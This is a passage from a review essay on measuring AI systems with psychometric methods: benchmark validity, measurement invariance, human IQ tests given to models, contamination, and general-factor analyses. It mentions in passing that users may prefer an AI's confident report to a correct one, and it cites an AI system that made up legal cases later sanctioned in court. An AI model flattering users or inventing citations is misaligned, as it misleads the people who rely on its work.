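Defenders of the higher figure reply that Hunter had data on the spread. The test's manual gives the standard deviation for each group of workers, and he compared these with that of the whole working population. The range also narrows after hiring, as weak performers leave and strong ones get promoted out of the job. Hunter, Schmidt and Le argued in 2006 that earlier meta-analyses had used the wrong formula for indirect restriction and had underestimated the correlation by about 25%.

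The argument depends largely on whether the whole working population fairly represents the applicants for a particular job. Applicants for accounting jobs have mostly studied accounting, so they probably differ less in ability than workers in general. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability*, also identify using national norms instead of local applicant pools as a source of overcorrection. But the overcorrection may be modest. In 1994 Sackett and a colleague found that applicants' scores varied only about 10% less than the population's. Reducing Hunter's U by 10%, to 1.35, lowers his estimate from 0.51 to about 0.46, still well above 0.31.

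In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, a reply to critics, Sackett's group favour the correction when researchers have the information to make it, and accept that some restriction is likely in many studies. The figure of 0.31 is therefore probably somewhat low for the data behind it.

*A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (Sackett, Demeke and colleagues, 2023) combined 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people, and found an even lower observed correlation of 0.16, or 0.22 after correction. Sackett's group has suggested that the correlation may be lower now because there are fewer manufacturing jobs and work depends more on dealing with people. Critics answer that jobs have become more complex, which should raise the correlation, and they suspect that the recent studies are unrepresentative.

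A correlation is easier to understand as a probability. If test scores and job performance follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, someone in the top half on the test has a probability of 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π of being in the top half for job performance.

| Estimate | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation | Chance that a top-half scorer is in the top half on the job |
|---|---|---|---|
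| Schmidt and Hunter | 0.28 | 0.51 | 67% |
| Sackett and colleagues, 20th-century data | 0.21 to 0.29 in four sets of studies | 0.31 | 60% |
| Sackett and colleagues, 21st-century data | 0.16 | 0.22 | 57% |

A coin toss would be right 50% of the time, so the field's years-long dispute is about whether the test gets 17, 10 or 7 more people in a hundred right than chance. Any of these gains can be worth having for an employer who hires thousands of people, but even the largest leaves a one-in-three chance of error for a single applicant. The dispute was still going in September 2025, when several of the critics published *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025).

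The choice of criterion matters too, because supervisors' ratings may reflect likeability as well as good work. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* reports a meta-analysis of four branches of the US military that measured performance with hands-on tests of job tasks instead. Performance correlated 0.44 with the armed forces' general qualifying test and 0.55 with combinations of aptitude tests chosen to suit the job. These figures include range corrections, so they don't settle that argument, but they suggest that a test can look weak because the measure of performance is poor. A study that validated an AI test against users' satisfaction would run the same risk, since users may prefer a confident report to a correct one.

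The human correlations do not carry over to AI systems, which may lack basic abilities that employers who use hiring tests take for granted in people. Researchers would have to estimate the correlation for AI systems from scratch, using a criterion measured on the systems' own work.

### How AI benchmarks fare

Before ChatGPT's release, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) objected in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* to treating a few influential benchmarks as measures of progress toward general AI. Their main examples were ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks. They argued that a benchmark can't stand for vision or language understanding in general, because it is a finite collection that particular people assembled for particular purposes. The title refers to a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly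 holds everything in the world. Their position paper did not count how many benchmarks have this problem.

To review language-model benchmarks, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 articles. The language model GPT-4o mini screened these down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers then selected the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each benchmark, a reviewer recorded what it was meant to measure, its tasks and scoring, and the claims made about it. GSM8K, for example, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its tasks are grade-school word problems, and an answer is scored as correct if it exactly matches the correct number.

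| Finding | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Offer some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compare results with another benchmark of something similar | 35.2% |
| Compare results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compare results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were of concepts with no agreed meaning, such as harmlessness, so only about 41% of the articles gave a definition that most researchers would accept. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About an eighth (12.3%) took all their items from data that was easy to get, and another 27.0% took some of them from such data.

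The 53.4% figure for validity evidence is generous because it includes articles that merely suggested their design captured what users want better than earlier designs did. A psychologist would treat that as a reason to expect validity and would then test for it.

The reviewers were not very consistent. Two people reviewed 46 of the articles, and their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Counts that depend more on judgement, such as how many definitions are contested, could easily shift by several points with other reviewers. The sample also ends in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies published elsewhere. Routine statistical testing is still probably not the norm, because more than four in five articles reported no statistical test, and checking whether an article reports one takes little judgement.

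### Estimating validity from the scores

Audits of single benchmarks can find wrong answer keys and badly written questions, but they can't show whether a reasoning benchmark measures reasoning. Two works from 2026 look for evidence in the scores of many models on many benchmarks.

In a master's thesis at Oxford, Kearns compares ways of inferring a few underlying abilities from a large set of scores. Psychologists use factor models, which explain the correlations among tests by a small number of hidden abilities. Applied to language models, these produce one dominant factor that seems to be a proxy for model size (the number of parameters). Size may explain why the scores correlate, just as age explains why children with bigger feet have larger vocabularies. Computer scientists have instead adapted scaling laws, which predict performance from size, but their statistical models don't account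 for measurement error and so fit the quirks of particular benchmarks.

Kearns combined the two approaches in a model where size affects abilities, and abilities affect scores, with some error. He fitted it to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of scores for open models. It explained these results more simply than the factor models did, and it predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting better than the scaling-law models did. This is progress toward separating ability from size, but better prediction does not show that an ability labelled "reasoning" is reasoning. The method also requires each model's size, which companies often keep secret for their best models.

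Desai and colleagues tested convergent and discriminant validity more directly. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge and 39 of safety concepts such as bias. They dropped four benchmarks that no longer separated the models and four whose results depended on answer formatting. If the labels are right, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. For most capabilities, benchmarks with the same label did not rank the models more alike than benchmarks with different labels, though those for summarisation did.

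The researchers then tried to predict whether a model would get a given question right. They held back a fifth of the results for each pair of benchmarks and predicted them twice, once with a single ability estimate per model and once with a separate estimate for each benchmark. When one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, separate estimates improved accuracy by 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They helped at least as much when both benchmarks tested reasoning, improving accuracy by 0.016. The method can detect a real difference, because the improvement was 0.062 when one benchmark tested whether models refuse harmful requests and the other tested whether they refuse harmless ones.

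This doesn't mean that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing in a language model. The open models in the sample ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and larger models tend to be better at everything. Mixing them is somewhat like testing six-year-olds together with adults, where almost any two abilities would correlate. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for general ability. A firm choosing among the five best models has the opposite problem, range restriction, because those models differ much less in ability. It may find that benchmarks that rank all 53 models similarly rank those five differently.

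A test's scoring format, which in Messick's terms lies outside the construct, also affected the rankings. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, pairs with the same format tended to rank models alike, and this effect was about twice as strong as that of sharing a concept (0.275 against 0.138). When the researchers distinguished only between benchmarks graded by another language model and all others, sharing a concept no longer made rankings more alike.

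The BBQ benchmark seems to be mislabeled as a test of social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that the question cannot be answered. A biased model might pick John, but so might an unbiased one that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ is often the only bias result companies report for a new commercial model, so a model could appear to have become less biased when it had only become better at reasoning.

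## Whether human tests measure the same thing in machines

Few AI benchmarks come with good evidence of what they measure. One alternative is to give AI systems the tests that psychologists have already validated for people. The Wechsler scale has norms, PIAAC has scores from 39 countries and economies, and decades of research connect hiring tests with job performance. Using these tests would also cost much less than building and validating new ones.

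This argument assumes that evidence about people also applies to machines. Studies of Digit Span show that people who can repeat long strings of digits tend to have good working memories, but they don't show that the same is true of machines.

### Equal ability, equal chances

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI, because a test can also work differently for two groups of people. An arithmetic question about batting averages is harder for someone who has never watched baseball, even if that person is as good at arithmetic as any fan. A test has measurement invariance if people of equal ability have the same chance of each score, whatever group they belong to:

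P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability)

The vertical bar means "given". Once we know a test taker's ability, learning their group should not change our prediction of their score. The groups can still have different average scores, as long as the gap comes from a difference in ability.

Often only some items break the rule, as the baseball question does. Psychologists call this differential item functioning. In the simplest model from item response theory,

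P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

so someone whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. If the item is 1.5 units harder for another group, a member of that group with the same ability has only an 18% chance.

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) looked for such items in tests that language models took in English and in other languages. An average of 48.3% of translated grade-school mathematics problems and 31.8% of translated MMLU items differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. Among the affected items, the chance of a correct answer shifted by roughly 38 percentage points. Poor translations may explain some of this. But changing the language was enough to break invariance for many items even though every test taker was a language model, and switching from people to machines is a bigger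 change.

There are also degrees of invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, write the score on an item as

score = α + λ × ability + error

where λ is how strongly the item depends on the ability and α is the item's starting level. Under configural invariance, the weakest kind, the same items go together in both groups. Metric invariance adds that each item has the same λ in both groups, and scalar invariance that it also has the same α. If α is higher for machines, perhaps because they have seen the item before, a machine will outscore a person of equal ability. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore treats comparisons between groups as uninterpretable without scalar invariance or its equivalent for ranked answers. Anyone who claims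 that an AI system reasons better than 80% of adults needs this strong form.

### Seven digits and 1,600 digits

A typical adult can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. A language model can copy the digits from its input, much as a person copies a phone number from a sheet of paper, and copying like this doesn't measure a person's working memory.

Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, tested Google's Gemini models on strings of up to 1,600 items. The models had to pick the matching string from four options. The wrong options contained small changes, such as two swapped digits. Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 2024, answered 12 of the 18 questions correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two later models in the study answered all 18 correctly.

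Digit span tests probably measure working memory in people but accurate copying in models. If they measured the same thing in both, these scores would mean that the newer models have more than 200 times the working memory of an adult.

An analysis of differential item functioning could completely miss that a test works differently in machines. It compares people and machines of equal ability, but estimates their ability from the same test. If every item is easier for machines by the same amount, no item stands out, and the machines appear to have more ability. Analysts normally guard against this with anchor items, which they assume work the same way in both groups, but no item in Digit Span does. The evidence has to come from outside the scores, in this case from knowing how a language model handles its input.

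### IQ tests for machines

In 2003, Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe described a small computer program that scored near the human average on several IQ tests. It recognised common types of question, such as number series, and applied a ready-made rule to each. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet explains that developers who know what kinds of problem the tests contain can solve the general form of each kind themselves and write the solution into the program. ANALOGY, a program from the 1960s, was built this way.

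Sanghi and Dowe's program could not hold a conversation, follow directions or learn a job, all of which a person with an average IQ score can do. In 2012, after a psychologist challenged AI researchers to test their systems with IQ tests, Dowe and José Hernández-Orallo replied with "IQ tests are not for machines, yet". The paper called IQ tests a better guide to intelligence than feats such as winning at chess, but argued that the tests rely on assumptions about the test taker that don't hold for machines.

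In a later OECD chapter, *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, Hernández-Orallo gave six reasons against using human tests directly, starting with the lack of measurement invariance. Another was that when "AI" is said to pass two tests, one system may have passed the first and a different system the second. This objection was strong when developers built a separate program for each task, but it is weaker now that a single model can take a whole battery of tests.

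Google researchers gave such a battery to language models in 2024. Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024), in *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, turned items from the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale into text or image prompts. Clinical psychologists scored the answers and converted them to index scores using the norms for people aged 25 to 29. The researchers left out the tests of processing speed, so they could not calculate a full IQ. These are some of the results, on scales where the human mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 15:

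| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |

GPT-4 Turbo's working memory index is 100 points above its perceptual reasoning index. If the two indexes correlate at about 0.6 in people, which is typical of such batteries, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 13 points. A gap of 100 points is then more than seven standard deviations, which practically no human being has. Scores on individual tests were uneven too. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored above the 99.9th percentile on general knowledge but at the 9th percentile on defining words, although people who do well on one usually do well on the other.

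An unusual profile doesn't by itself prove that the tests measure something else in machines. A system could really have excellent working memory and very poor visual reasoning. But the norms are little help in interpreting such a profile, because they come from people who don't combine abilities in this way.

The test procedure for the models also differed from the standard one. The researchers acknowledged that seeing all the text at once gave the models an advantage in some tests. In others, they left in instructions such as "Listen", and some models answered that they could not hear. Those responses result from how the test was administered and don't measure memory.

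The 2024 profile is now out of date. The 2026 study gave newer models new tests modelled on the Wechsler scale, with harder items and no human norms. On visual pattern puzzles, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 28.9% right, where guessing would give 20%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 80.0%. On finding what is missing from a picture, the score rose from 53.1% to 79.6%. The paper calls progress on this kind of visual task "largely stagnant" and suggests that the way the models are built may limit it. That is hard to accept, since the newest model made fewer than half as many errors as the oldest. Without norms, though, nobody can say where Gemini 3.1 Pro would rank among adults.

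### What is hard for whom

In *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, written for the OECD in the GPT-3 era, Ernest Davis argued that human tests rely on a human sense of difficulty. A program of that time might answer a school science exam question about what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts, but fail to answer whether one can fold a watermelon. Exam writers never ask the second question because every pupil knows the answer.

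How hard a question is for people often doesn't predict how hard it is for machines. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) used item response theory to estimate how hard benchmark questions are for language models, and compared the results with human measures of difficulty, such as experts' ratings. In most datasets the two had little or no positive correlation. Competition mathematics is an exception. *RIDE* (2025) found that models tended to be less accurate on problems that people rated as harder, with a rank correlation of −0.52 between difficulty rating and accuracy.

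Even when language models and people rank questions similarly by difficulty, they may differ in how difficult they find each one. Some researchers estimate the difficulty of new exam questions by having language models answer them in place of students. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) describes a case in which the estimates had a typical error of 1.90, on questions whose difficulty ranged from −2 to 2. If the difficulties were spread evenly over that range, giving every question the middle value would have produced a typical error of about 1.15.

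This affects how a test is given as well as how it is scored. In Digit Span, a part ends when the test taker fails both strings of a pair, because a person who fails at six digits will almost certainly fail at eight. An AI system that fails an easy pair but could have solved harder ones gets no credit for them.

Davis also pointed out that human tests don't reward answering "I don't know", though knowing when to say so is important at work. And he worried about rare errors that no sensible person would make. A test with a few hundred questions will probably miss an error that occurs once in 10,000 cases, and the makers of human tests had no reason to look for it.

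### Contamination

When a system has seen the test items in training, its score can rise without any rise in ability, which breaks invariance. This contamination does the most damage to puzzles, where a memorised solution looks the same as a reasoned one. It matters less for Digit Span, where the question contains the answer and there is nothing to memorise beforehand. It also matters less for general knowledge questions, such as who was the first president of the United States, because a system that learned the answer in training has the knowledge the item is meant to test.

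Outsiders can rarely search a commercial model's training data, so evaluators look for signs of contamination in its test scores. If a system does worse on reworded items, it may have memorised the originals, but it may also be sensitive to wording. Davis describes a test that GPT-3 failed because of a stray space at the end of a line, a failure that need not have involved memorisation.

Another method is to write new items of the same kind. Suppose a system gets 90% on the published items and 70% on new ones. If people get 80% on both sets, the sets are equally hard, and the system's drop suggests memorisation. If people also do 20 points worse on the new items, the new items are harder. Without human scores, the evaluator can't tell which explanation is right. Benjamin Recht and colleagues had this difficulty in 2019 when they rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image collections. Accuracy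 fell, but they attributed the drop mainly to slightly harder pictures.

Burnell and colleagues recommend keeping test items private and having an independent party audit the items and the results. This prevents copying at first, but testing a commercial model usually means sending the items to its developer's servers.

Keeping items private also doesn't help if the whole test has a flaw. For the SNLI dataset, crowd workers read a sentence and wrote a second one that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. They often made a contradiction by adding a word such as "not". As Davis recounts, a program could classify the pairs fairly accurately without reading the first sentence. New items from the same workers would have contained the same clues, so the program would have done well on those too.

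### Direct tests of structure

If a battery measures the same abilities in people and machines, its tests should also relate to one another in similar ways. Hou and colleagues checked this with their 54 open-weight models. They sorted their 13 tasks into five groups taken from psychology, such as working memory and social reasoning. They then left out one family of models at a time and predicted its score on each task from its general level on the other tasks. If the groups correspond to real abilities in the models, adding the scores on the other tasks in the same group should improve the prediction. They compared the improvement with that from all 600,600 ways of dividing the tasks into groups of the same sizes. The psychological groups had no reliable advantage over random ones.

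This is evidence against applying the human labels to models, but it is limited. Many laboratory tasks show a strong average effect but don't reliably distinguish between people, so some of the groups might be weak in people too. The largest model had 141 billion parameters, and 51 of the 54 models answered without first writing out any reasoning.

The models' errors also differed from people's. In the Stroop task, the test taker names a colour while ignoring a word that may name a different one. When the word conflicted with the colour, people's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 92.5%, and the models' fell from 92.6% to 55.5%. In another task, people hear a list of words five times and recall about one and a half more words each round. The models' recall fell slightly each round. The list stayed in their input, so they had nothing to learn, and the task couldn't measure learning as it does in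 people.

The most direct invariance test so far concerns personality. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) gave language models information about particular people, had the models answer a personality questionnaire as those people, and compared the answers with the people's own. Configural invariance, the weakest kind, held for some models, and for others only after the researchers removed questions. It failed for Qwen 3.5 Plus when the model was told only how the people had behaved in experiments on biases in judgement. Whether the questionnaire works the same way therefore depends on both the model and the prompt.

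Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores did not match how the models behaved in realistic tasks, and in some cases higher scores went with less of the behaviour they should have predicted. This result may not extend to tests of ability, because a model can easily give the approved answer on a test of attitudes, but knowing which answers people approve of doesn't help it solve a hard reasoning item.

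No published study appears to have tested scalar invariance between people and AI systems across a battery of cognitive abilities. Such a study would need to compare a sample of people with a sample of machines, and Sühr and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what the machine sample should be. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many are variants of a few originals. It is also unclear whether a model counts as one test taker or as a population, since different instructions can make it answer like different people.

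### Tests built for AI

Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and build tests for AI instead. They compare giving a language model a human test to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse, and a reading of zero wouldn't mean it was dead. Human tests were calibrated on people, so their items may relate differently to ability in a machine. The ability being tested may also be a poor way to describe how machines differ from one another. New tests should start from how AI systems vary.

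The comparison is persuasive for personality tests and Digit Span, but it isn't necessarily so for every test. A kitchen scale weighs a robot arm as accurately as a human one. A test of finding the total on an invoice may work similarly, because the result means the same thing whether a person or a machine finds it. Sühr and colleagues also warn of harm outside research, citing three lawyers whom a US judge sanctioned for using cases that an AI system had made up. The incident is a good reason to check an AI system's legal work, but it isn't evidence that exam scores had misled the lawyers.

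Building a test for AI doesn't guarantee validity either. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) is an early attempt, with 240 questions about models' own tendencies. The researchers found five dimensions in the answers, including verbosity, and found them again when they split the data in half. But the statistical model's fit fell short of the usual thresholds, and the verbosity dimension changed considerably when the researchers left out OpenAI's four models. The models' self-reports also differed from their behavior. In addition, a test made only for machines may have no meaningful human scores, which would make it hard to compare machines with working adults.

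Burnell and colleagues defend measuring AI systems against human abilities. Their framework measures what a system can accomplish, not how it does so. On this view, it doesn't matter that a model copies digits instead of remembering them. An employer who needs long numbers reproduced without error has no reason to care either.

This reply works as long as the claim is about the tasks in the test. It is weaker when the score is supposed to predict something else. Burnell and colleagues, for example, expect a system that scores above the human median in all ten of their faculties to perform well in many real-world contexts. For people, a high digit span suggests that they can also follow a conversation while taking notes, because both draw on working memory. A model that gets its score by copying may or may not manage this, because its method affects which other tasks it can do.

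The two sides could agree on much in practice. Burnell and colleagues want new, private tasks and fresh human baselines, and they expect some human abilities to be irrelevant to machines. Sühr and colleagues accept that comparing people and models on the same tasks can be informative. They still disagree about whether the results should be given names such as "memory" and "reasoning" before anyone has shown that they predict what those names suggest.

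### Scores that are useful without invariance

Many claims about AI systems don't depend on invariance between people and machines, although they need other evidence.

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| The system answered 95% of these questions correctly | Accurate grading |
| It outscored 99% of a sample of adults on this test | The same tasks and conditions for both |
| System A does better than system B on this test | Enough items to rule out chance, and no contamination |
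| AI systems with higher scores make fewer bookkeeping errors | Data on the systems' own bookkeeping |
| The system has a better working memory than 99% of adults | Scalar invariance, and evidence that the test measures working memory in both |

Ranking AI systems is the most robust of these uses. Sühr and colleagues note that when researchers rebuilt image test sets, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed much the same. They add that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. Commercial models rarely are, so a model that leads on one mathematics test may not lead on the next.

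A low score can also be useful. If a system can't solve an item that nearly every adult can, its developers know what to investigate, provided the system understood the instructions.

For predictions about work, a test that suits people may be the wrong one for machines. Davis gives the example of typists, whom employers tested for speed and errors per page. Word processors displaced many typists, but neither measure would have helped to judge the software.

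## What general intelligence could mean in a machine

Anyone building a test of general intelligence for machines must first define general intelligence. Psychologists usually mean a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation among scores on different tests. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter instead defined intelligence as success across all the environments that a computer could simulate. In 2019 François Chollet defined it as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Researchers have measured machines in all three ways, and each result depended heavily on which tasks they counted.

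### Why test scores go together

People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, even if the tests look unrelated. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation across a wide range of tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. Spearman reported this pattern in 1904 and explained it by a single ability, which he called g, that contributes to every test:

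score on a test = loading × g + whatever is specific to that test

A test's loading is how strongly it depends on g. If the parts of the scores specific to each test are unrelated and the scores are standardised, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. Suppose vocabulary, arithmetic and puzzles have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Vocabulary then correlates 0.56 with arithmetic and 0.48 with puzzles, and arithmetic correlates 0.42 with puzzles.

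Researchers see only the correlations and must infer the loadings from them, a procedure called factor analysis. Here, 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 gives 0.64, the square of vocabulary's loading, so g accounts for 64% of the variance in vocabulary scores. The average across the three tests is about 50%. In real batteries of human tests, g typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance.

A single factor usually fits three tests, because the model has three loadings to match three correlations. With ten tests, it has only ten loadings to match 45 correlations, so it can fail to fit, and researchers then add narrower factors for groups of similar tests. Principal component analysis, a related method, finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most among test takers.

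Neither method shows why the scores correlate. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews several explanations that don't require a single general ability. Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that each test draws on a sample of many small mental processes, and that tests correlate because their samples overlap. A more recent theory holds that abilities help one another develop. For example, reading adds to vocabulary, and vocabulary makes reading easier. On these accounts, g summarises test scores without causing them, much as a price index summarises prices.

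### One factor or three

Researchers can apply the same methods to AI by treating each model as a test taker and each benchmark as a test. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and three factors described the scores better than one. The researchers called the factors comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text).

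These names are interpretations, and some tasks don't fit them. The first author had classed a test of spotting toxic comments as comprehension, but its scores correlated with those on the reasoning tasks. Two tests of deductive reasoning correlated only weakly with those tasks. BBQ, which is meant to measure social bias, was grouped with reasoning, as it was in Desai and colleagues' later study. The statistical fit was also poor, scoring 0.70 on an index for which researchers usually want at least 0.95, though a second method better suited to small samples produced a similar grouping.

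Ilić and Gignac had far more models. In March 2024 they downloaded results for 3,862 from a public repository, then removed near copies, partly by comparing the models' names, until 591 remained. Scores on 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. They had expected to find four narrower abilities from a theory of human intelligence, including fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. A statistical model with these four abilities gave impossible results, such as negative variances. They found only one narrower factor, which combined knowledge with reading.

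Later studies also point to one dominant dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor across ten widely used benchmarks, and Krakauer found a single factor across five benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was only somewhat higher for pairs in the same subject category (0.79) than for pairs in different categories (0.68).

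| Study | AI models | Tests | Factors or components | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | Three | 82% together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One general, one narrower | 65.6% by the general factor |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One | 90% |

The three-factor result is less of an exception than it looks, because the three factors also correlate with one another, at 0.43, 0.51 and 0.22. Applying Spearman's calculation to these correlations gives a general factor above them, with loadings of about 1.0 for comprehension, 0.5 for reasoning and 0.4 for language modelling. This result is very uncertain with 29 models, since the lowest correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.14 to 0.53.

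The choice of tests probably explains much of the remaining difference. The 2023 study included four pure language modelling tasks. Models trained to follow instructions did worse on these and better on reasoning, which separates the two factors. Ilić and Gignac used no such tasks, and nine of their 12 tests came from MMLU. The *ADELE technical blog*, about a method for rating what benchmark items demand, argues that factor analysis needs a set of tests that covers most of the relevant abilities. Psychologists took decades to assemble such a set for people, and machines may need a different one.

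### What a general factor does not show

The general factor seems to be stronger in AI models than in people. This may be partly because, as Ilić and Gignac point out, a model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, so its scores contain less of the random error that weakens correlations. When they kept only the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.63. Their tests were also narrower than a human battery, with nothing on spatial ability. But even the verbal parts of the Wechsler scale correlate with one another at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people.

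Scores also correlate because newer models tend to be better at everything. When Krakauer removed a straight-line trend in release dates from each benchmark, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, so time explains some of the correlation but not most of it. Model size, which Kearns suspected was behind the dominant factor, and the computing power used in training may explain more. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor correlated 0.54 with the number of parameters. A larger model trained on more text will probably be better at both law and algebra, even if the two depend on separate mechanisms.

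Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened as developers specialise. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. He acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm this. After removing the first component from the five-benchmark data, he found that the ten remaining correlations averaged −0.24 and seven were negative, which he took as a sign of specialisation hidden by the general factor. But the five benchmarks count almost equally toward that component, and in that case removing it forces the remaining correlations to average about −0.25 for any set of models, so only which pairs stay positive is informative.

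Even a clear general factor would describe differences among models, not the structure inside one. Suppose someone measured every desktop computer sold since 1985. Processor speed, memory and disk space would correlate strongly, because all three improved over the years and expensive machines have more of each. Yet the processor, memory and disk are separate parts, and any one can fail without the others. Conversely, if every model had the same general reasoning mechanism, it would not appear as a factor, because factor analysis detects only what varies.

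A general factor also doesn't show how capable the individuals or systems tested are. Researchers have reported one in dogs and deer. Gignac and a colleague have proposed using "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean the pattern of positive correlations. Under that definition, AGI could exist among very weak systems. This would be consistent with how psychologists use the term "general intelligence", but most people who ask whether AGI has arrived want to know how capable a system is.

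### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one dimension captures most of the differences among models, a single number can summarise them. But few models have scores on the same benchmarks. Developers stop reporting results on old ones once top systems score near 100%, and newer ones didn't exist when the older models came out.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes how Epoch AI compares models that were tested on different benchmarks. Suppose an old model was tested on an easy benchmark and a medium one, and a new model was tested on the same medium benchmark and a hard one. Their scores on the medium benchmark show how far apart the models are. Given that gap, their other scores show how much harder the hard benchmark is than the easy one, even though neither model was tested on both. With enough overlaps, every model and benchmark can go on one scale.

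Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

This is the item response model used for human tests, with two changes. It treats a whole benchmark as one item, and it gives each benchmark a slope, meaning how quickly scores rise with capability. In Epoch's example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. As capability goes from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

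A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% after adjustment, because scores near 0% or 100% carry little information. The version in Epoch AI's *Overview* uses 41 benchmarks. Epoch then rescales the capabilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares the index to an IQ test, since both are meant to capture a broad capability. The comparison holds statistically, but the index has no population norms. An IQ of 115 gives a person's position among other people, while an index of 150 means only that a model is level with GPT-5. Epoch says single values are meaningless except in comparison with others. It also warns that equal steps on the index may not correspond to equal steps in anything else, which matters to forecasters who extrapolate from it.

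Placing people and AI models on the same scale wouldn't be easy, because they find different things hard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. The model scored 7.8% on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that members of the public can solve. A single capability number can't express both results, because the mathematics would place the model above nearly everyone and the games would place it below many people.

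The index seems fairly robust for comparing models. *Messier* (2026) built a similar scale from the results of individual tasks, using the same slope for every task. Its ranking of 74 models correlated at 0.84 with Epoch's. This supports the index's reliability more than its validity, since both rankings summarise benchmark results and would share any fault common to benchmarks. For example, developers who train for popular benchmarks could raise their models' positions in both rankings.

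### Universal intelligence

A general factor depends on which tests the researchers happened to include. Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that avoided this choice by including every possible task. They described intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then wrote it as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

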